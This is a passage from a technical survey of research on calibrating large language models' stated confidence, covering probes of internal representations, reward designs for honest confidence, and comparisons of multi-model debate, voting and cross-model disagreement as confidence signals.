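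Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They measured accuracy on each question by sampling 50 answers, and read the models' internal values at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. In the base version of Qwen, which was not trained to follow instructions, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt did not mention confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked only for a rating. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

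A cosine near 0 is weak evidence by itself, because almost any two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine near 0. Miao and Ungar therefore repeated the comparison with ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence. Removing the accuracy directions left stated confidence 96–99% as predictable as before, so the two kinds of information seem to be separate. But in this analysis the accuracy directions accounted for only 17–28% of the variation in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5. The figure of 0.80 may therefore overstate how precise the model's information about its accuracy is.

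They also corrected the stated numbers by adjusting the model's internal values. Like Cheng and colleagues, they added or subtracted a confidence direction, which moved Llama's average stated confidence on MATH problems from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%. Then, for each question, they adjusted the values so that the model would state roughly the probe's estimate. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. But the better number comes from the probe, and the published comparison doesn't include reporting the probe's estimate directly, which anyone with access to the internal values could do.

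### Confidence before and after the answer

Miao and Ungar also report that reasoning worsens the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy inside the model, which they call the "reasoning contamination effect". They took the difference in average internal values between high and low stated confidence, and compared it with the difference between high and low accuracy. When Qwen only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between the two differences reached as high as +0.26. When it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the differences pointed in opposing directions. The two extremes come from different layers.

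The name is too strong, because the model had not yet reasoned when its internal values were recorded. The combined prompt asks for the rating first and the solution afterwards, and the values come from the end of the prompt. The experiment shows that asking for both tasks changes how the model represents its confidence, but it did not measure confidence stated after a chain of thought. The models are also small and have no training in long reasoning, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether the pattern holds in larger ones. Their result is therefore compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that stated confidence becomes more accurate as a reasoning model works through a problem.

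Confidence stated after an answer seems to depend on an assessment of that answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Google's Gemma 3 27B, mainly on TriviaQA. They showed the model a question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence without reasoning first. A model processes text from left to right, so its internal values at the line break just after the answer can't reflect the later request for a rating. Changing those values still changed the rating. When the researchers copied them from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking the model from accessing the question and answer while it gave the rating had little effect.

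Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model assesses its answer immediately after writing it and retrieves that assessment when asked. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the values after the answer explained a further 38%. The stated number therefore reflects more than token probability, but that doesn't make it more accurate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability of its answers.

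In the reasoning model Magistral Small, the values after the answer also contained confidence information. Erasing it there had little effect because the chain of thought contained the same information in many places. This is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment, in which removing parts of the reasoning changed the stated confidence.

### What a probe may be detecting

Probes also outperform stated confidence in models that reason. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained only on TriviaQA had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the stated number on other factual questions too. On MATH-500, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched accuracy. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model was right only 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence. The ECE of its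 stated numbers was 0.093, while a probe's was 0.044.

Such comparisons favour the probe because it learns from answers marked right or wrong. Part of its lower ECE may come from the kind of correction Platt scaling provides, so a higher AUROC is better evidence that the internal values contain information that is missing from the stated number.

A probe can also succeed by detecting which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early in the reasoning, internal values added little to a measure of question difficulty in comparisons across questions, though they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Miao and Ungar's probe reads the values before the model answers, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to answer the question correctly. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns more generally that a probe may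 learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) avoids part of this problem by testing for a specific fault, corrupted input. The model's internal values showed the fault clearly, but its stated confidence reflected little more than whether the output looked plausible.

### A reward for honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution, and stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the same reward as Wang, Ma and Liu, which also takes the error of the stated confidence into account. For a confidence *q* and an outcome *z* (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

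$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The reward is then 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and −*q*² with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,\bigl[1 - (1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when the stated probability *q* equals the true probability *p*, so any other number lowers the expected reward. If *p* is 0.7, stating 0.70 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 0.95 gives 0.43. When *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

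Without the reward for correctness, the training could favor absurd answers. An honest model's expected reward would be −*p*(1 − *p*), or −0.21 at *p* = 0.7, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. A logarithmic penalty, the kind Zhu and colleagues used to train debaters, can create the same incentive even when combined with a reward for correctness. With equal weights, an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, still worse than the absurd answer's 0. The squared penalty avoids this when combined with the reward for correctness because it never exceeds 1.

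The *p* in this derivation is the best estimate the model can make from the information it has. If that information doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its overall accuracy every time. Doing so can lower ECE without raising AUROC, so a rise in AUROC is better evidence that training has brought out information about individual answers.

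### How much the reward improves the number

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Training and source of the score | HotpotQA | Six other question sets |
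|---|---|---|
| No reward training, stated | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 0.36 / 0.72 | 0.42 / 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Combined reward, stated | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.68 |

With the correctness reward alone, the model answered 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 1, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence for every answer. But its token probabilities ranked the answers fairly well, so the model had information that its stated confidence did not reflect. The combined reward raised the stated confidence's AUROC almost to that of the token probabilities, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1%).

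The probe read only the last layer, so its low AUROC may understate the information available in the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found the strongest signal about 60–65% of the way through the layers, and layers closer to the output gave weaker results on new question sets.

The improvement carried over only partly to other questions, where expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.21. The model could also assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

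Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of reasoning about uncertainty. The model trained with the combined reward writes an analysis of its uncertainty before the number. Without the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only on correctness for the same analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other question sets. The reward mattered far more than the instruction.

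It is harder to establish whether the training brings out an existing estimate or creates a new one. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward that is algebraically the same. ECE on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell to 0.166. Stating 35.8% for every answer would have scored 0.230, so the model had learned to distinguish between answers. Its internal values stayed similar to those of the original model, and Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence structure that was already there. But their plots relate that structure to stated confidence, so they don't show how well the original structure separated right answers from wrong ones.

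### Separate targets before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence twice, before and after reasoning. The reward compares the first number with the share of 32 attempts at the question that succeed, and the second with whether the particular answer is correct. On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806 for the second number. With Damani and colleagues' reward in the same setup, the values were 0.092 and 0.753. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods gave similar results.

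In another method in the comparison, the model states its confidence only before reasoning. On the larger model, this method's ECE was 0.023, almost as low as CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. The model had learned to state nearly the same number every time, as the derivation predicts for a model that can't distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

The table shows how the average confidence of the two CALIBER models changed between the two statements.

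| Model and questions | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.785 → 0.835 | 0.626 → 0.545 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.641 → 0.813 | 0.514 → 0.540 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.936 → 0.868 | 0.912 → 0.646 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.899 → 0.797 | 0.885 → 0.525 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.878 → 0.534 | 0.876 → 0.443 |

The gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers grew in every row, for example from 0.16 to 0.29 for the smaller model on mathematics. This is direct evidence that a trained model can use its reasoning and answer to improve its stated confidence. The larger model's results are less clear because its first stated confidence was about 0.9 on every set, even on SimpleQA, where it got only 5% right. Some of its later improvement came from correcting that poor first estimate.

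The choice of target also matters. Swapping the two targets raised the larger model's ECE on mathematics from 0.022 to 0.087. The smaller model did slightly better on mathematics after the swap, but both models did worse on the other three question sets.

### Confidence values that models rarely state

A reward can improve only the numbers that a model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5. If the model states value *i* with probability $\pi_i$, the training changes its preference for that value in proportion to

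$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for the value and *J* is the model's average reward. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model can state either 0.95 or 0.40. If it states 0.40 half the time, the push towards that number is about 0.076. If it does so only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.003, although the number is just as good.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before the reward training begins. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 60% of the answers are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one gets 0.3. They then use equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns to state the target confidence for wrong answers,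 but it isn't trained on the reasoning in them.

Preparing Qwen3-8B with CalibSFT before training it with Damani and colleagues' reward lowered average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematical question sets and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight others. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on the mathematical sets and from 0.694 to 0.713 on the others. Both measures also improved with four other reward methods. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on the non-mathematical questions from 0.657 to 0.612, so it does not replace reward training.

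Wang, Luo and colleagues report a training run in which the reward lowered ECE without raising AUROC, but on their mathematical test sets the reward alone raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. The narrow starting range limits what the reward can achieve but doesn't prevent a model from learning to rank its answers.

### Whether the wording matches internal certainty

People who read a chain of thought also judge confidence from its wording. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this wording matches the model's internal certainty. A separate model rated how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. The paper compared this rating with three estimates of internal certainty: one from token probabilities and the model's internal values, one from token probabilities alone, and one from the share of ten new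 continuations that agreed with the step. For each estimate, a step's faithfulness is 1 minus the difference between the rating and the estimate.

Training on long chains of thought made the wording less faithful. The table shows SuperGPQA results for two ordinary models and for versions of them trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The columns for internal certainty and faithfulness use the estimate that combines token probabilities with internal values.

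| Model | Decisiveness of wording | Internal certainty | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.821 → 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.884 → 0.642 |

Training made the models' wording much more hesitant but, by this estimate, did not make them less certain. When estimated from token probabilities alone, Qwen's certainty fell from 0.909 to 0.822, much less than its decisiveness did. Average faithfulness barely changed when prompts told reasoning models to express their uncertainty faithfully, or told them that they had good insight into it.

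How closely a model's wording matches its certainty depends on which internal estimate is used to measure that certainty. Across whole chains of thought, the decisiveness of the wording had a rank correlation of 0.631 with token probabilities but only 0.104 with agreement among continuations. Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single level of certainty for its words to match.

None of the three estimates measures whether the final answer is right, so wording that faithfully reflects them can still mislead. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 6.3% of the questions correctly. Its wording scored 0.68 for decisiveness, close to all three internal estimates (0.65 to 0.73).

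## Does dialogue add anything to independent answers?

A discussion among models should be compared with independent answers that use the same number of calls. If *N* models each answer a question and then revise their answers over *T* rounds, the discussion takes *N*(1 + *T*) calls. Five models and two rounds take 15 calls, so the fair comparison is with 15 independent answers, from one model or several. Even that favours the discussion slightly, because its models also read one another's answers and so process more text per call. Much of the evidence for dialogue comes from comparisons with only one or a few independent answers. In tests closer to equal compute, independent answers have usually done at least as well.

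### Repeated answers from reasoning models

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much each additional answer from the same model improves a confidence score. They tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) on 17 tasks. For each question, they collected ten answers with stated confidences, then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of them at random.

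The comparison covers three scores for the most common answer: the average confidence stated with it, its consistency, and the average of those two. If two answers agree, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, consistency is 1, average stated confidence is 0.85, and the combined score is 0.925. If the two answers differ, the program picks one at random. If that answer has a stated confidence of 90%, its consistency is 0.5 and its combined score is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the three models.

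| Questions and score | 1 answer | 2 answers | 5 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics, consistency | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics, combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science, stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Science, consistency | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Science, combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
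| Humanities, stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities, consistency | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities, combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, two answers with the combined score did better than eight answers with either score alone. The same was true in 14 of the 17 tasks, all except AIME, GPQA and law. A likely reason for the gain from the second answer is that two answers can only agree or differ, which leaves most questions tied on consistency, and the stated confidence breaks those ties. The gain can't come from better answers, because picking at random between two different answers is no more accurate on average than answering once. The exact weighting hardly mattered as long as both scores counted.

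Stated confidence also compares better with agreement among answers than it did in 2023, when Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among five answers ranked answers far better than one stated number. In these reasoning models, one stated number did about as well as agreement among five answers on science questions. Del and colleagues report only AUROC, so their results don't show whether the combined score is calibrated.

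The benefit of combining signals may not extend to ordinary models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions and found that a combination of signals ranked answers no better than consistency alone (a rank correlation with correctness of 0.30 against 0.31), but the margins of error are wide with so few questions.

Del and colleagues also tried using the extra call for a review, the simplest kind of dialogue, in which a second pass read the full reasoning and rated the answer. The best of three review prompts reached an AUROC of 0.738 in mathematics and 0.764 on three science tasks. Using the extra call for a second independent answer, with the combined score, reached 0.842 in mathematics and 0.796 on the same science tasks. For these models, answering again was a better use of the second call than checking the first answer. A longer examination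 with follow-up questions might do better, but they did not test one.

### Discussion compared with a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) is the most direct test of discussion itself. It separates collecting several answers from having the models discuss them, and tests how much each contributes to debate. It also provides the mathematical model that Zhu and colleagues later extended to debaters who share their confidence.

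A debater's belief in an answer is again that answer's share of its running counts, and it replies at random according to those beliefs. Suppose a debater's counts add up to *A*, its belief in the right answer is *p*, and it hears *n* replies from debaters whose average belief in the right answer is $\bar{p}$. On average, $n\bar{p}$ of those replies are right, so its expected belief afterwards is

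$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{A\,p + n\,\bar{p}}{A + n}.$$

If $\bar{p}$ equals *p*, as it does for copies of one model that all hear each other, the expected belief is still *p*. The belief is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, so further rounds don't raise the average chance of a right answer. A debater that listens to better-informed ones does improve, but Choi and colleagues show that a collective measure of belief stays constant in mixed groups.

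Voting, by contrast, magnifies a small advantage. If each of five debaters independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right 68% of the time, and that figure approaches 100% as more voters are added. This works only if the model gives the right answer most often. If it gives a wrong answer most often, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

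The conclusion about debate depends on the assumption that debaters count answers without weighing reasons, so a sound argument has no more influence than a bad one. Supporters of debate would reject this assumption. The mathematics can't settle whether language models can recognise a good argument that they failed to find themselves. If they can, right answers should spread more easily than wrong ones, and beliefs should drift towards the truth.

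The experiments suggest that the models tested mostly could not improve their answers through debate. Choi and colleagues had five copies of Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B debate seven sets of questions on arithmetic, medicine, logic, common sense and people's preferences between replies. The average accuracy of the individual debaters stayed nearly flat from round to round. The table shows the accuracy of the group's final vote when every debater saw all the others' answers.

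| Method | Calls per question | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Five answers and a vote | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The immediate vote scored higher than debate with a third of the calls. For Qwen, the whole difference comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%, so the ten extra calls per question made almost no difference. Llama did worse with debate even without arithmetic (67.2% against 69.7%). With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, the two methods scored within half a point of each other on both sets tested.

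Debate did better than the vote in one setting, medical questions with prompts that assigned roles such as doctor or psychologist. Two rounds of debate scored 84.2% there, and the vote scored 82.4%. On GSM8K, with other roles, debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make right answers spread. In one version, a debater that gave the right answer at any point kept it for the rest of the debate, which raised Qwen's average above 82%. This version requires the answer key and preserves lucky guesses, so it overstates what better persuasion could achieve. In a practical version, each debater adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. This reached 76.3% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the immediate vote.

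These tests measure accuracy, not confidence. Discussion has a further disadvantage for confidence scores, because agreement is weaker evidence once some models have given in to others, as happened in Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams.

### When two models agree

Separate answers from different models avoid that problem only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They agree on 58% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 49 / 58 = 84% of the time.

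Now suppose that both models are wrong on 20% of questions. Each is then wrong alone on another 10%, and both are right on the remaining 60%. They agree on 80% of questions, and an agreed answer is right 60 / 80 = 75% of the time, only slightly above each model's overall accuracy of 70%.

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Agreed answers that are right | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
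| Independent | 49% | 9% | 84% | 0.70 |
| Partly shared | 60% | 20% | 75% | 0.60 |
| Identical | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.50 |

The last column applies to a user who takes the first model's answer and uses the second model only to confirm it. When the two models share some of their errors, the second contradicts just a third of the first one's mistakes.

The overlap depends on how often each model is wrong and on how strongly the errors are correlated. For error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is

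$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study false claims that two models both accept. In the example above, a 20% overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52.

Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when a question has more than two options, because two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. Suppose the models in the example are both right on 60% of four-option questions and both wrong on 20%, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. They then agree on a wrong answer for 12% of questions, so an agreed answer is right 60 / 72 = 83% of the time. If the same models erred independently and chose randomly among the wrong options, an agreed answer would be right 94% of the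 time.

### How much real models' errors overlap

The 60% in that example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which examined the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

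A shared developer explained little of this. After accounting for accuracy and other features, pairs of models from the same company agreed on errors only two to seven percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their developers and designs differed. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models that agree on the correct answer are then marked wrong.

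Models' errors can overlap more in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Newer models' errors are no more independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average correlation of 0.46 between the errors of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mix of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average was 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. If two models were each 70% accurate on yes-or-no questions, an answer they agreed on would be right 76% of the time at the first correlation and 77% at the second. Both figures are much closer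 to the example with shared errors than to the one with independent errors.

Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models understate how often a large group fails together. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in a larger pool were wrong on 5.2%, about two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. That estimate rests on only 17 problems. Neither a vote nor a debate that ends by selecting one of the original answers can be right on such problems. A debate could in principle do better if it led a model to an answer that none had given at first.

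Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With *k* models and an average error correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to less than 2.6 independent votes.

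When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. A user who calculated confidence as if the votes were independent would therefore have been far too sure. Agreement did help separate easier questions from harder ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of all questions, but on only about 63% of those where at least one model dissented, as calculated from Kohli's counts. The answers counted as right were the majority judgements of 100 people on sentences about which people often disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable alternative readings.

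### Does a different family help?

Drawing more answers from one model helps only so much, because the model may repeat the same mistake. Ding analysed results with 50 answers per question from the same model. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. When asked for it, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases, compared with 39% when not asked.

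Adding a model from a second family would catch only some of these errors. In a smaller check on three Claude models, Ding found similar overconfidence, and the two smaller models gave the same wrong answers as GPT more often than expected by chance.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors, using 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used two kinds of probe to read each model's verdict on true and false claims from its internal activations. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

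The formula shows why lower correlation helps so little, and why a second model's accuracy matters more than its family. For two models that are each right 70% of the time, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the accuracy of agreed answers from 77% to 79%. Raising both models' accuracy to 80% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would raise the accuracy of agreed answers to 88%.

These results seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that few of one model's consistent errors were also consistent errors for a model from another family. However, they counted only mistakes that the second model repeated in every attempt, and that model was much larger. Using a model from a different family still reduces shared errors on average, but it does not make the two models' errors independent.

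Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers didn't contradict each other. Cross-examination also misses errors when a model's answers are consistent.

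### Using disagreement without dialogue

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares uncertainty scores based on ten answers from one model with scores based on the same total number of answers, two from each of five models. The five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, came from different developers and had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

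Their method measures how similar in meaning the answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Uncertainty within the model is 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers. Uncertainty about the choice of model is that average similarity minus the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, and the other models' answers have an average similarity to it of 0.2, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.8. The sum, 0.8, flags an error that comparing only the model's own answers would miss. The similarity among the model's own answers cancels out of the sum, so the final score is 1 minus the average similarity to the other models' answers.

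This score had a higher average AUROC than the single-model score on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on translation from German, but small on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. For larger models on SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method works best when a question has one right answer that all the models would phrase alike. On tasks such as summarising, good answers can differ, so disagreement is a weaker sign of error. Hamidieh and colleagues give a similar explanation for TruthfulQA, but its questions also prompt common misconceptions, which several models may share.

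Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use the second model even more cheaply. It writes nothing. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each of the *T* tokens in that answer. The score is the second model's perplexity, a standard measure of surprise:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

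If the second model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 to the two tokens of an answer, the score is 10. If it assigns 0.5 to both, the score is 2. Only the second model's probabilities are needed, so the first can be a commercial model whose token probabilities are hidden.

Across 15 pairs of small open models, surprise averaged an AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token-level uncertainty. On trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). The next table compares surprise with other methods on pairs where the second model scored more than five points higher in accuracy than the first.

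| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model asked whether the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model's own answer, checked for a match | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Ten answers from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

The second model's own answer was much more useful than its opinion of the first model's answer. That opinion was close to guessing on every set except GSM8K. The second model's answer also beat ten answers from the first model on three of the four sets. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be better judges, but the result is still a reason for caution about any dialogue that shows a model an answer before asking for its verdict.

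The advantage partly reflects the second model's greater accuracy. On GSM8K, one pair used a model with 90% accuracy to check one with 24%. A user who had both would take the better model's answer. In a pair with nearly equal accuracy on TriviaQA, surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana did not test a weaker model checking a stronger one, which is the situation a user would face when checking a leading commercial model with an open one.

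### Combining the scores of two debaters

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) offers the best evidence that a discussion can contribute to a confidence score. Two models answer separately, exchange their reasoning once, and answer again. Each model has one confidence score from before the exchange and one from after, either stated by the model or derived from its token probabilities. Before using these scores, the researchers correct them using answers already marked right or wrong.

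The method then takes two steps. A model's second answer replaces its first only if its confidence has risen by more than a set amount, which the researchers learn from marked answers. The two remaining scores, $c_1$ and $c_2$, then combine into one. If the models agree, and their evidence is independent, the combined confidence *c* comes from multiplying their odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

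$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{c_1}{1-c_1} \times \frac{c_2}{1-c_2}.$$

If two models agree and each is 70% confident, each answer has odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. Multiplying the two odds gives about 5.44, or 84% confidence, as in the earlier example with independent errors. If the models disagree, the method keeps the more confident answer but lowers its score. An answer at 80% opposed by one at 60% drops to 73%.

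This formula overstates confidence because debaters share evidence. The correction converts the combined score to log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, multiplies it by a discount *w*, and converts it back. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. The median discount turns the 84% into 75%, the value in the earlier example where both models were wrong on 20% of questions. For stated confidence, the discount lowered ECE from 0.112 to 0.063 and hardly changed the ranking of answers.

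Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairs of open models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions about science, reading, political stance and hate speech. To test how well each method ranked answers by confidence, they progressively discarded the least confident answers and measured the accuracy of the rest. The combined score did better than a single model, ordinary debate, and debate held only when the models disagreed. Its median lead over debate held only on disagreement was a little over two points. Ordinary debate made answers worse on four of the five question sets, so part of the benefit probably comes from rejecting second answers that the exchange had made worse.

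They also removed each part of the method in turn. Combining the two first answers without any exchange gave significantly worse scores than the full method. This suggests that the exchange added information, but the full method could also draw on four answers instead of two. To match that number, the version without an exchange would have needed two independent answers from each model.
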